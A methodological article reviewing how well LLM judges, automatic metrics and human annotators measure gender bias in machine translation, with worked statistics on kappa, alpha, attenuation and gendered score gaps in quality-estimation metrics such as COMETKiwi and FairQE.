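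GPT-4o's accuracy of 92% and macro F1 of 0.87 are averages over the four languages. Savoldi and colleagues also give the results for each, based on about 250 translations per language:

| Target language | Accuracy: GPT-4o | Macro F1: GPT-4o | Accuracy: Qwen 2.5 72B | Macro F1: Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Italian | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
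| Greek | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o, the judge, mislabeled one translation in 25 in Spanish and one in nine in Greek. Comparisons of neutral translation between the two languages therefore mix the difference in the judge's accuracy with any difference in the translations. There are also few human labels for correcting individual results. The study has 1,000 labels for 80 combinations of model, prompt and language, or about 12 each.

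The researchers seem to have understood the difference between averages and individual labels. They used GPT-4o's labels to compare models and prompts. To study which parts of the prompt influenced Qwen 2.5 72B when it produced a neutral translation, they needed to know which translations were neutral. They had language experts label those translations by hand, starting from about 2,000 sentences, to avoid errors from the automatic judge.

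Lee and colleagues reported that their judge agreed with people 93% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because its kappa was only 0.691. If the judge and the annotators used the label "accurate" about equally often, these figures imply that each used it for roughly 87% of the translations. A program that always answered "accurate" would then have agreed with people about 87% of the time.

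Lee and colleagues' judge also tended to be lenient. In all six of its tests on human translations, its recall for correct gender was higher than its precision, meaning that it accepted wrong genders more often than it rejected right ones. This would make translation systems look better than they are.

### The same judge on different systems

In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of translations from four systems into four languages. Their 510 English sentences, such as "The clever assistant finished the work", never state the person's gender. The researchers labelled each translation as masculine, feminine, neutral or an error, and GPT-4o chose from the same four labels. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels.

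| System | Greek | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Google Translate | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

When GPT-4o judged Greek translations, its kappa was 0.85 for DeepL but only 0.36 for EuroLLM, although the English sentences were the same. GPT-4o seldom used the label "error", and EuroLLM made the most errors, so a judge that seemed reliable on DeepL's translations would have judged EuroLLM's poorly. GPT-4o also did worse on its own translations than on those of DeepL and Google Translate. We can't tell from the table whether this has anything to do with judging its own output, partly because kappa also falls when one label becomes more dominant.

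The Dutch results have a different cause. Many Dutch job titles are grammatically masculine but apply to anyone, and the annotators labelled them neutral if the main Dutch dictionary lists them for all genders. GPT-4o labelled most of them masculine. This looks more like a different definition of "neutral" than a misreading of the sentence, and the mismatch might shrink if the prompt explained the rule. GPT-4o's labels would still have made the measurement badly wrong, showing a strong masculine default when 60% to 75% of each system's Dutch translations were neutral by the human labels.

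mGeNTE and GENDEROUS both used GPT-4o but got very different results. Their prompts, labels and sentences also differed, so a validation result applies to the whole setup, not just the model.

### Scores instead of labels

In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) trained language models to write gender-inclusive Polish, which often means giving both the masculine and feminine forms of a noun. They then had the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and one human evaluator rate 114 English–Polish translations from 1 to 5.

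For gender inclusivity, the judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at Pearson's r = 0.517 and Spearman's ρ = 0.539. All the translations came from one system, so these coefficients aren't comparable with the values above 0.9 that other studies report across systems. Still, an r of 0.517 means that a linear fit on the judge's ratings explains only about 27% of the variation in the human ratings. Wróblewska and Żuk conclude that the judge approximates human judgments, which is fair for averages but overstates how closely it matches human ratings of individual translations.

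The judge was also stricter. They split the translations into two halves by BLEU score and averaged the inclusivity ratings in each:

| Translations | Human rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Higher BLEU | 4.25 | 3.26 |
| Lower BLEU | 3.58 | 2.95 |

The judge ranked the two halves in the same order as the human evaluator, but its ratings were 0.6 to 1 point lower, and its gap between the halves was less than 50% of the evaluator's. The correlation coefficient reflects neither difference. A pass mark of 4 based on human ratings would, if applied to the judge's ratings, reject many translations that the evaluator had accepted.

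This judge was too strict and Lee and colleagues' judge was too lenient, so no general rule can correct a language model's judgments of gender. Finding out whether a judge is too strict or too lenient on a given task requires human labels for that task.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the Qwen3 judge from 2025, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes. A test from another field gives some idea of what to expect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, for a J of 0.84.

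The study then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs. It calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the papers and varying the two error rates, so the intervals account for the small number of human labels. They don't account for any difference in error rates between the 164 pairs and the rest, which the study lists as a limitation.

A gender judge with the same error rates would be far better than the Italian classifier, but it would still overcount neutral translations when they are rare. It would label about nine of Amazon's 200 translations neutral, and about six of those would be gendered. The measured neutral share would be about 4.5%, which is three times the human figure of 1.5%, compared with the classifier's 24%.

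## How reliable are the human judgements?

Validation treats human labels as correct, but annotators make mistakes, interpret instructions differently and sometimes hold different opinions. Any of these can make a good metric look bad. Researchers therefore report how well their annotators agree. These figures are easy to misread, especially when nearly all the translations are correct.

### Two translators per language

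Currey and colleagues validated MT-GenEval's gender accuracy metric on translations from English into eight languages. Each test sentence refers to a person by profession, such as "the librarian", and only an earlier sentence shows the person's gender. The researchers sampled 600 sentences, 100 for each combination of a female or male person with a stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral profession.

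Three commercial systems translated the sentences. For each language, two professional translators read each translation along with the earlier sentences and marked whether it had the right gender. Without telling the annotators, the researchers also mixed in the human reference translations, which should have been almost entirely correct.

| Target language | Metric's F-score | α on system output | References accepted | α on references |
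|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.89 | 0.94 | 97.6% | 0.89 |
| German | 0.82 | 0.96 | 92.2% | 0.84 |
| Arabic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 95.8% | 0.72 |
| Portuguese | 0.86 | 0.89 | 91.4% | 0.68 |
| Italian | 0.83 | 0.86 | 97.4% | 0.65 |
| French | 0.86 | 0.82 | 98.3% | 0.25 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.70 | 97.1% | 0.25 |
| Russian | 0.84 | 0.77 | 97.0% | 0.16 |

Currey and colleagues conclude that the metric matches human judgements reasonably well. But people judged about 61% of the Hindi system translations correct, so a program that accepted every translation would have an F-score of about 0.76 for the label "correct", not far below the metric's 0.80.

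The metric's F-scores are similar in German (0.82) and Hindi (0.80). But based on the α values, the two German annotators would score about 0.98 against each other, and the two Hindi annotators only about 0.87. The metric therefore falls short of a second annotator by about 0.16 in German and 0.07 in Hindi.

### Why α can be low when nearly everything is correct

The very low values of α for the French, Hindi and Russian references may not mean that the annotators were careless, because α also depends on the mix of labels. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 5% of translations at random. They label 800 system translations, half of which are correct, and 800 references, all of which are correct.

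| | System translations | References |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 362 | 722 |
| Only annotator 1 accepts | 38 | 38 |
| Only annotator 2 accepts | 38 | 38 |
| Both reject | 362 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| α | 0.81 | 0.00 |

The annotators are equally careful in both columns and agree equally often. On the references, however, each accepts 95% of the translations, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would also agree 90.5% of the time. Since α measures agreement beyond that level, it is zero for the references.

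If the annotators never rejected the same reference, α would be slightly negative. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes the same effect for Cohen's kappa, which can fall below zero even when raw agreement is high. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had people record whether research papers state their annotators' country of origin, which few papers do. Those people agreed 88.7% of the time, but their α was −0.05.

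Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical)* (2023) summarizes both sides. Kilem Gwet objects that the usual correction for chance agreement treats every rating as though it were assigned at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve for any measure when the items are nearly all alike.

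Raw agreement and α are both useful because they measure different things. In the example, an α of zero correctly indicates that the annotators' rejections are useless for finding bad references, since there are none. It doesn't show that the annotators are careless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside α for this reason.

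Skewed labels don't necessarily produce a low α, however. The Spanish annotator accepted 97.6% of the references, about the same share as the Russian annotator, but α was 0.89. The two Spanish annotators must have rejected mostly the same few references, which suggests that those references had real faults.

### Random slips or one strict annotator?

Currey and colleagues suggest instead that the values were low because some annotators were biased in how they judged gender and rejected correct references too often. They therefore based the systems' accuracy scores on only the "preferred" annotator in each language, the one who accepted more references.

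Random slips and a strict annotator can produce nearly the same α. In Russian, the preferred annotator accepted 97% of the 600 references and so rejected 18. Here are two ways the other annotator could have behaved:

| | Random slips | One strict annotator |
|---|---|---|
| References the preferred annotator rejects | 18 | 18 |
| References the other annotator rejects | 18 | 122 |
| References both reject | 3 | 18 |
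| Raw agreement on references | 95% | 83% |
| α on references | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Expected α on system output | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The last row assumes that the annotators treat system translations as they treat references. Slips would then lower α only slightly on system output, where the labels are fairly balanced, but a strict annotator would lower it noticeably. The published value is 0.77, so the Russian figures fit Currey and colleagues' explanation much better.

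Strictness alone probably doesn't explain the lower agreement on system output in French and Hindi. By the same calculation, it would give an α of about 0.91 in French and 0.85 in Hindi, but the published values are 0.82 and 0.70. Machine translations can also be clumsy or inconsistent about gender, which makes them harder to judge than references.

The two annotators' counts for the references would largely settle whether they disagreed because one was strict or because both made slips. If one was strict, that person should have rejected what the other accepted in nearly all the disagreements. If both made slips, the disagreements should run about equally in both directions. Having the annotators label some translations a second time would also help, because a person is unlikely to repeat a random slip but will probably repeat a strict judgement.

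The scores depend on the annotator. If the other Russian annotator was as strict here as in the table, the systems' accuracy would be about 47% using that person's labels, compared with 57% using the preferred annotator's. The three systems differ from each other by less than 1 point.

Choosing the annotator who accepts more references is sensible if the references are good, but it also favours anyone who accepts everything. MT-GenEval allows a better check because each of these test sentences has a second reference with the wrong gender, which a careful annotator would reject while accepting the correct one.

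Currey and colleagues also tried to validate the metric on the other part of MT-GenEval, where each English sentence has a female and a male version. They stopped because the annotators agreed so poorly, and concluded that the task was difficult and required more training. They give no agreement figure, but skewed labels may have contributed here too, since gender is explicit in these sentences and systems often get it right. According to the metric, the best of the researchers' own models translated both versions correctly in 91% of pairs. That score and the others for this part of the test suite lack human validation, though omitting the validation was better than publishing one based on labels the researchers didn't trust.

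### "Is it neutral?" and "Is it acceptable?"

The same annotators can agree closely on one question and poorly on another. In their 2024 study of neutral translation into Italian, Savoldi and colleagues asked annotators whether each translation was neutral, gendered or partly neutral. They also asked them to rate on a four-point scale how acceptable its neutral wording was, meaning how fluent and faithful to the source. Three annotators divided up the translations, but all three judged the same 10% so that the researchers could measure agreement.

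On the first question, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.89. The annotators found that all their disagreements were oversights and corrected them.

The intraclass correlation for acceptability was only 0.48, which means that roughly half of the variation in ratings came from differences between translations and the rest from disagreement between raters. Like α on a numerical scale, this statistic gives larger disagreements more weight. Savoldi and colleagues used a version that ignores some raters being consistently stricter than others, so the low figure means that the annotators disagreed about which translations were better.

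(Kappa and the intraclass correlation are different statistics, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.48 is only a rough guide. The annotators also found most of the neutral wordings at least fairly good, and a narrow range of quality lowers an intraclass correlation much as skewed labels lower α.)

The annotators disagreed, for example, about GPT-4's translation of "journalists and human rights activists", which used phrases meaning "people working in journalism" and "people active in human rights defence". Two annotators disliked the repetition of "people", but one of them rated the wording somewhat acceptable and the other somewhat unacceptable. The third rated it unacceptable, partly because somebody who works in journalism isn't necessarily a journalist.

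On a scale from 1 to 4, a translation that all three annotators find "somewhat unacceptable" (2) has the same average rating as one that two annotators reject outright (1) and the third considers perfectly good (4). Validating a metric only against averages doesn't test whether it can tell these cases apart, even though a publisher might care a lot about whether a wording is mildly awkward for everyone or divides its readers.

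Savoldi and colleagues released the individual annotations and did not make the annotators agree on one acceptability rating. They argue that several judgements of the same wording can be valid, and that opinions of neutral language depend on people's attitudes and on how often they encounter it. I find this convincing for acceptability, but not as a justification for disagreement about whether *contento* is masculine.

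To separate differences of opinion from carelessness, researchers can ask people to rate the same translation twice. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contrastive ESA*, where professional translators scored the general quality of English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100. Under the standard method, two scores for the same translation differed by 5.9 points on average when they came from the same person, and by 15.9 when they came from different people. Momentary inconsistency therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement between people, although some of it could arise because some translators were consistently stricter than others. The translators could return to earlier screens, which may have made them look more consistent than they were.

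When Zouhar and colleagues added a tutorial and described what each range of scores means, the difference between annotators fell to 13.4 points. Low agreement can therefore come from vague guidelines as well as differences of opinion, so researchers should try improving the guidelines before concluding that a question is subjective.

### How unreliable ratings lower a correlation

Random errors in human ratings reduce their correlation with a metric, even if the metric is perfect. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast cells, explains why. Errors that are unrelated to anything else cancel out, on average, in the numerator of Pearson's r. In the denominator they increase the spread of the scores, so r falls. Psychologists call this attenuation, and its formula comes from Charles Spearman:

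Observed r = true r × √(reliability of metric × reliability of human ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't due to measurement error. Researchers can estimate it by correlating two independent sets of ratings of the same items.

Suppose a metric's true correlation with acceptability is 0.80, and its reliability is 1 in this sense because it always gives the same translation the same score. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.48, as in the Italian study, the observed correlation will be about 0.80 × √0.48 ≈ 0.55. Averaging the ratings of three such annotators would raise their reliability to about 0.73 and the observed correlation to about 0.69, without any change to the metric.

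Unreliable human ratings lower the observed r, and dividing r by the square root of the ratings' reliability corrects for this. Wróblewska and Żuk, for example, found a correlation of 0.517 between a language model's ratings of inclusive Polish and those of one human evaluator. If that evaluator's ratings had a reliability of 0.48, the corrected correlation would be about 0.75. But we can't estimate reliability from a single set of ratings, and using a figure from three Italian annotators who answered a different question would be little better than guessing.

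Correcting a correlation for attenuation is legitimate only under fairly strict conditions. The reliability estimate has to come from the same kind of annotators and translations as the correlation, because reliability depends on how much the translations vary in quality. Errors in the human scores also have to be unrelated to the metric's errors. INES fails this second condition because its human score reused the metrics' own labels, so the correction would inflate the correlation further.

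The correction also assumes that disagreement between annotators is error. If annotators hold different opinions about acceptability, the "true" score in the formula is an average opinion that perhaps none of them holds. A corrected coefficient then estimates how well the metric would track the average of many similar annotators, not how well it predicts one reader's opinion, for which the uncorrected coefficient is more relevant.

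Even when these conditions hold, the corrected correlation may be very imprecise. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Researchers who report a corrected correlation should also report the uncorrected one and the reliability estimate.

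Correcting correlations for unreliable human ratings rarely helps in choosing between two metrics. If both metrics are deterministic programs and researchers compare them with the same human ratings, the correction divides both coefficients by the same number, so the metric with the higher correlation stays ahead. The correction also doesn't detect errors that annotators share. If two people both overlook unnecessary masculine forms, they will agree perfectly and have a reliability of 1.

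### Who the annotators are

Annotators who agree can still share the same errors, so it matters who they are and what they know about the study. All three annotators in the 2024 Italian study co-wrote the paper. One of them had written the annotation guidelines and the neutral translations used as examples in GPT-4's prompts.

Authors have an advantage as annotators because they know the guidelines well. The Italian team also held a trial round and revised the instructions before starting, and it hid which system had produced each translation. But people who developed the rules together will probably agree more than outsiders would. All three annotators were also very familiar with neutral language, so their ratings may not match those of readers who seldom see it.

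The risk is greater when authors judge a metric they proposed, because they may know which answer favours it. In the Italian study, the researchers mainly evaluated GPT-4, and they published the poor results of the classifier that some of them had helped develop. The concern is stronger for INES, because Savoldi and colleagues had proposed one of the two metrics they compared. Annotators from outside the team would have made the comparison more convincing.

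Other studies rely on one annotator. For *ConGA*, Rescigno and colleagues had a trained linguist label the gender of every person mentioned in the English sentences and every gendered form in the Italian translations. The linguist followed explicit rules, which they say made the labelling objective and consistent. The rules help, but some labels still require judgement, such as whether the context implies that a person is a woman. The linguist marked 909 of the 1,559 English mentions as ambiguous, and without a second annotator we can't tell how many of those another linguist would have labelled differently.

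Professional annotators from outside the team can be biased too. One annotator working on MT-GenEval had to rewrite a sentence about a female nurse to be about a man, and changed "nurse" to "male nurse". The instructions prohibited this because "nurse" already applies to both men and women. Currey and colleagues had women create half the data and men the other half, which may balance some biases but won't remove those that men and women share.

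Papers often omit the details readers need to judge how reliable the annotations are. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported where the annotators came from in 90.4% of tasks and described their expertise in 86.5%. They mentioned training in only 18.7% and language proficiency in 24.0%, although a judgement about gender in Hindi or Russian depends heavily on how well the annotator knows the language. About 60% of tasks had no agreement statistic, including those with a single annotator, where none was possible.

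Authors did the annotation themselves in 6.7% of tasks from 2018 to 2021 and 10.5% from 2022 to 2025. The true share may be higher, since some papers don't identify their annotators. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output gave less detail than those that used people to build a dataset, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that the evaluation papers are especially likely to omit that the annotators were authors.

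These percentages describe what papers report, and researchers may have trained annotators or tested their language skills without mentioning it. The sample also favours papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, so reporting in other papers could be worse.

Readers need both raw and chance-corrected agreement between annotators, but even studies that report agreement often give only one. For WinoMT, Stanovsky and colleagues published only raw agreement, while Currey and colleagues published α without raw agreement. A table counting each combination of the two annotators' labels would let readers calculate both figures and see whether one annotator was stricter than the other.

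## Can a metric agree with people overall and still treat genders unequally?

Studies usually report one agreement figure or correlation for feminine and masculine translations together. A metric can do well on that figure while making many more mistakes on one gender than the other. It may then show a gender gap that doesn't exist, or miss one that does.

### A false gap

Suppose every system in a comparison is equally accurate on feminine and masculine items, with a true accuracy of a on both. The metric accepts 97% of correct masculine forms but only 85% of correct feminine ones, and it wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect forms of either gender. (An Italian word list could cause something like this if the metric counted every unlisted form as wrong. A male lawyer is *avvocato*, but a female lawyer can be *avvocata* or *avvocatessa*, and the list might contain only one of them.) The measured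 accuracies are:

Feminine = 0.85a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.80a

Masculine = 0.97a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.92a

With equal numbers of feminine and masculine items, the overall score is 0.05 + 0.86a, where a is the true accuracy. The score rises linearly with a, so the correlation between them is exactly r = 1.

| True accuracy, both genders | Measured, feminine | Measured, masculine | False gap |
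|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 51.0% | 6.0 points |
| 80% | 69.0% | 78.6% | 9.6 points |
| 95% | 81.0% | 92.4% | 11.4 points |

The false gap is 0.12a, so it grows as systems improve. A researcher comparing old systems with new ones would conclude that accuracy and bias had both increased. The metric can also hide a real gap. A system that got 90% of feminine forms and 78% of masculine forms right would score about 77% on both.

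Checking the labels one by one doesn't reveal unequal treatment if the results are pooled across genders. At a = 0.8, the metric labels 92% of items correctly, the average of 87% for feminine items and 97% for masculine ones. Using the Rogan–Gladen method to correct the scores with pooled error rates would widen the false gap from 9.6 to 11.2 points. Correcting each gender's score with its own error rates gives the true figure of 80% for both.

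### Scoring the same sentence in two genders

Quality estimation metrics are a real example of the problem. These learned metrics score a translation using the source text but no reference translation. Many are trained on human ratings. COMETKiwi, for example, was trained on ratings from earlier WMT comparisons, according to Lavie and colleagues.

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) tested 11 of these metrics for gender bias. Seven were trained metrics from the CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX families. The other four were general language models, including GPT-4o, prompted to give a score from 0 to 100. Most of the tests used pairs of human translations that differed only in their gendered words, so any difference in score had to come from the metric's response to those words.

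When the source didn't state the person's gender, most metrics scored the masculine translation significantly higher than the feminine one in most of the eight target languages. The MetricX models came closest to scoring the two equally. Within the CometKiwi family, the gap in favor of the masculine translation grew with model size.

All the metrics except MetricX and Mistral 7B also scored gender-neutral translations significantly below gendered ones. Zaranis and colleagues argue that neutral translations should score at least as high here, and ideally higher, because the source gives no gender. This result is harder to interpret than the masculine–feminine one because neutral versions often reword whole phrases, so a lower score could partly reflect longer or clumsier wording.

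Another test used cases where the gender was known and counted an error whenever a metric failed to score the correct form above the wrong one. When the gender was clear from the sentence itself, 10 of the 11 metrics made more errors on feminine sentences on average. The exception was CometKiwi 23 XXL, which also had the lowest error rate, 7%.

The differences were larger when only the preceding sentence showed the gender. These metrics normally score single sentences, so the researchers added the preceding sentence to both the source and the translation. In one version they left the added sentence in English in both places, and in the other they machine-translated it before adding it to the translation. The table gives error rates averaged over eight languages.

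| Metric | Added context | All errors | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | English | 28% | 32% | 25% |
| CometKiwi 22 | Translated | 19% | 10% | 28% |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | English | 14% | 9% | 19% |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | Translated | 14% | 8% | 19% |
| xCOMET XL | English | 29% | 11% | 45% |
| xCOMET XL | Translated | 24% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | English | 44% | 24% | 61% |

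Translating the context reduced CometKiwi 22's total error rate by a third, but all of the improvement was on masculine sentences, and errors on feminine ones rose slightly. Anyone comparing overall accuracy would still prefer the version with translated context.

Zaranis and colleagues summarize the imbalance by dividing the feminine error rate by the masculine one in each language and averaging the ratios. For CometKiwi 22 with translated context, the average ratio is 6.68, although the average error rates, 28% for feminine and 10% for masculine, have a ratio of only 2.8. Languages with very few masculine errors have very large ratios, which raise the average. The ratio was 10.8 in Russian and 0.8 in Arabic, so the separate error rates are more informative than either summary.

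A ratio near 1 doesn't make a metric good, either. A metric that ignored gender completely would have a ratio of 1 and be useless for this purpose. Mistral 7B's ratio was only 1.22, but it failed on 79% of masculine sentences and 96% of feminine ones. It gave both versions the same score in 85% of pairs, which counts as an error.

How a metric scores human translations may not predict how it scores machine output. Zaranis and colleagues repeated the test with Google Translate's output, keeping only pairs in which both versions had the correct gender and similar BLEU scores. All seven trained metrics now made more errors on feminine sentences. CometKiwi 23 XXL had looked best on human translations, but its ratio rose from 0.87 to 1.62.

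### Filtering data and choosing translations

Small score differences matter when developers use a metric to filter training data. They often collect translated sentences from the web and discard those that score below a threshold. Zaranis and colleagues found that, with CometKiwi 23 XXL and a typical threshold of 0.8, this filter would keep 75% of masculine Italian translations but only 63% of the feminine translations of the same sentences. If 30% of a collection were feminine, filtering at these rates would reduce the feminine share of the training data to about 26%, even though nobody had judged the discarded translations to be worse.

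Developers also use these metrics to choose among candidate translations. Zaranis and colleagues used the model TowerInstruct to generate 50 candidate translations of each sentence with unstated gender, then used a metric to select the best one. They measured the imbalance by subtracting matches with the masculine reference from matches with the feminine one, so a negative number means more masculine output. The imbalance was −45.7 for the model's ordinary output, −46.8 after selection with CometKiwi 22 and −43.5 after selection with CometKiwi 23 XXL.

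Such reranking amplified gender bias with only one of the two metrics, and by about 1 point, although the paper's introduction says that it amplifies bias in general. The translation model caused nearly all the imbalance. CometKiwi 23 XXL had the stronger masculine preference in the paired test, yet reranking with it slightly reduced the imbalance. A paired test can therefore show that a metric has a preference without predicting the effect of reranking candidates that differ in many other ways.

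### GAMBIT+

*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) tested the same preference on a much larger scale. Its source texts mention people by occupation without giving a gender, such as a professor lecturing on quantum mechanics. The dataset covers 33 language pairs, from English, Finnish and Turkish into 11 target languages. Each pair has 8,771 source texts, each with a masculine and a feminine translation.

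A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translated each text with the occupation in one gender and then changed the gender. A newer Claude model checked a tenth of the pairs and found that gender was the only difference in 87% of them in Icelandic and 98% in Portuguese, with the other languages in between. The researchers read about 100 of the pairs it rejected and found that most were fine. But their Icelandic example adds "Mr" to one version and "Mrs" to the other, which the source doesn't justify. Icelandic had some of the largest score differences, and added titles may be one reason.

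Participants in WMT's 2025 comparison ran their metrics on the texts. All ten metrics in the analysis gave the two versions scores that differed by a statistically significant amount. With so many texts, even a tiny difference would be significant, so the size of the difference matters more than its significance. For COMETKiwi 22, the average difference was 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To make metrics comparable, Filandrianos and colleagues also express each difference as a percentage of the metric's observed range. These percentages run from 3% to 104%. An average difference can't be larger than the range of the scores, so the range used for the 104% figure must be too narrow, perhaps because it comes from averages instead of individual scores. The averages also ignore direction, so a metric that favoured masculine forms in half the texts and feminine forms in the other half could still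 have a large average difference.

The results by occupation show which gender the scores favoured. Averaged over all metrics, the scores favoured masculine forms most for occupations such as ships' engineers and plumbers, and feminine forms most for fashion models, child care workers and midwives. The masculine preference was stronger. The tenth most masculine-leaning occupation had an average difference of 15.4%, more than double the 7.2% for the most feminine-leaning one. The metrics differed on the ten most feminine-leaning occupations. MetricX-25 favoured feminine forms in all ten, while Polycand-2 favoured masculine forms in nine.

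One of the ten metrics was a sentinel that takes only the translation as input. It too favoured masculine forms in all ten of the most masculine-leaning occupations, so at least part of the preference can come from the target-language wording alone.

Differences were larger on average with English as the source language than with Finnish or Turkish, and Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that English gender associations may influence the metrics. But UvA-MT, the metric with the 104% difference, ran only on the English texts and so raises only the English averages, which may be a simpler explanation.

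### Can a metric be corrected without losing agreement?

*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction to an existing quality estimation metric. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, looks for words in the source that state a gender or leave it open, then rewrites the translation in the other possible genders, including a neutral version where one is natural. The existing metric scores every version. The language model also scores the translation, with instructions to count a wrong gender as an error but to ignore which gender was chosen when several are valid.

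The two scores are then combined, with more weight on the language model when the original metric seems biased:

B = 5 × (b₁ + b₂)

w = B / (1 + B)

Final score = w × language model's score + (1 − w) × original score

For unstated gender, b₁ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores the original metric gives the versions. For stated gender, b₂ is meant to capture how far a version with the wrong gender outscores the right one. If the versions' scores differ by 0.02, w is about 0.09 and the original score hardly changes, while a difference of 0.2 makes w 0.5.

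The table compares each metric's gender preference with its agreement with human ratings. The first column is the feminine score divided by the masculine score when gender is unstated, averaged here over six languages, so 1 means no average preference. The second is WMT's 2023 summary of agreement with professional ratings of English–German translations. It averages pairwise accuracy and r at system and sentence level, after rescaling r to run from 0 to 1.

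| Metric | Feminine/masculine score | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.971 | 0.830 |
| FairQE with COMETKiwi 22 | 0.994 | 0.812 |
| FairQE with MetricX 24 L | 0.984 | 0.806 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XL | 0.955 | 0.764 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.987 | 0.750 |
| COMETKiwi 22 | 0.985 | 0.743 |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.980 | 0.734 |

FairQE removed more than half of COMETKiwi 22's average masculine preference. When gender was stated, the share of Hindi pairs in which the correct form scored higher rose from 55.3% to 74.0%. Agreement with human ratings also rose, from 0.743 to 0.812. That increase probably comes mostly from adding a capable language model, GPT-4.1 mini, since GEMBA-MQM uses the same model and agrees with human ratings even better.

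Among the five existing metrics, the two that agree best with people, GEMBA-MQM and COMETKiwi 23 XL, also have the strongest masculine preference. Five metrics are too few to establish a trend, but they show that choosing the metric with the highest agreement can mean choosing one of the most biased.

A metric can also have an average ratio near 1 and still score the genders unequally in individual sentences, because a preference for the masculine in some can cancel a preference for the feminine in others. The standard deviation of FairQE's ratios was higher than COMETKiwi 22's in four of the six languages, including Spanish (0.035 against 0.033).

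Jang and colleagues describe a case where FairQE's correction widens the score gap between masculine and feminine translations. The source sentence mentions "all those adventurers", which Spanish can translate with *aventureros* or *aventureras*. COMETKiwi 22 scored the masculine version 0.7605 and the feminine 0.7467. The language model gave both 95 out of 100, but it had detected a gender cue only in the feminine version, perhaps because the masculine plural can refer to a mixed group. FairQE therefore left the masculine score unchanged and raised the feminine one to 0.8420, so a small preference for the masculine version became a much larger preference for the feminine.

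This error may not be isolated. With COMETKiwi 23 XL, FairQE's average ratio in German went from 0.991, a masculine preference, to 1.022, a feminine one, although the language model's own score favoured masculine forms. Combining two masculine-leaning scores would be unlikely to produce a feminine preference if the weights were the same for masculine and feminine versions. Some of the improvement in the averages may therefore come from correcting feminine translations more often than masculine ones.

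### What if people prefer masculine forms too?

If human raters also give masculine translations higher scores, a metric that shares their preference will correlate with them better than a fair one. Suppose half the translations are masculine, their quality varies with a standard deviation of σ, and raters add b points to the masculine ones. A metric that measured quality perfectly would have this correlation with the ratings:

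r = σ / √(σ² + b²/4)

With σ = 10 and b = 10, a fair metric would have an r of 0.89 with the biased raters, while a metric that shared their bias would have an r of 1. With b = 2, the fair metric's r would be 0.995, almost as high as the biased metric's. Likewise, a metric with a 2-point bias would have an r of 0.995 with perfectly fair raters. Correlation with general quality ratings is therefore a poor way to detect a small gender bias in either the metric or the raters.

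Some evidence suggests that people rate neutral forms lower than gendered ones. In *Social Perception of Non-Binary Individuals*, participants gave gendered texts an average of 4.04 for comprehensibility and neutral ones 2.54, but rated masculine and feminine texts about equally. The results for inclusive German are mixed. *The Influence of the Gender Asterisk (“Gendersternchen”) on Comprehensibility and Interest* (Friedrich, Drößler and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments comparing masculine-only texts with texts using an asterisk to include all genders. The asterisk made no difference to comprehensibility in the first experiment but significantly reduced it in the second. *Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures* gives plausible reasons for lower ratings: inclusive forms are usually longer and less familiar.

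The evidence for a general preference for masculine over feminine forms is weaker. *How to make a difference* points out that German masculine plurals can refer to everyone, while feminine plurals usually refer only to women. The masculine and feminine translations of a sentence about "teachers" therefore differ slightly in meaning. Raters might reasonably prefer the masculine one, and it may be wrong to expect a metric to score the two equally. This argument hardly applies to a sentence about one particular professor.

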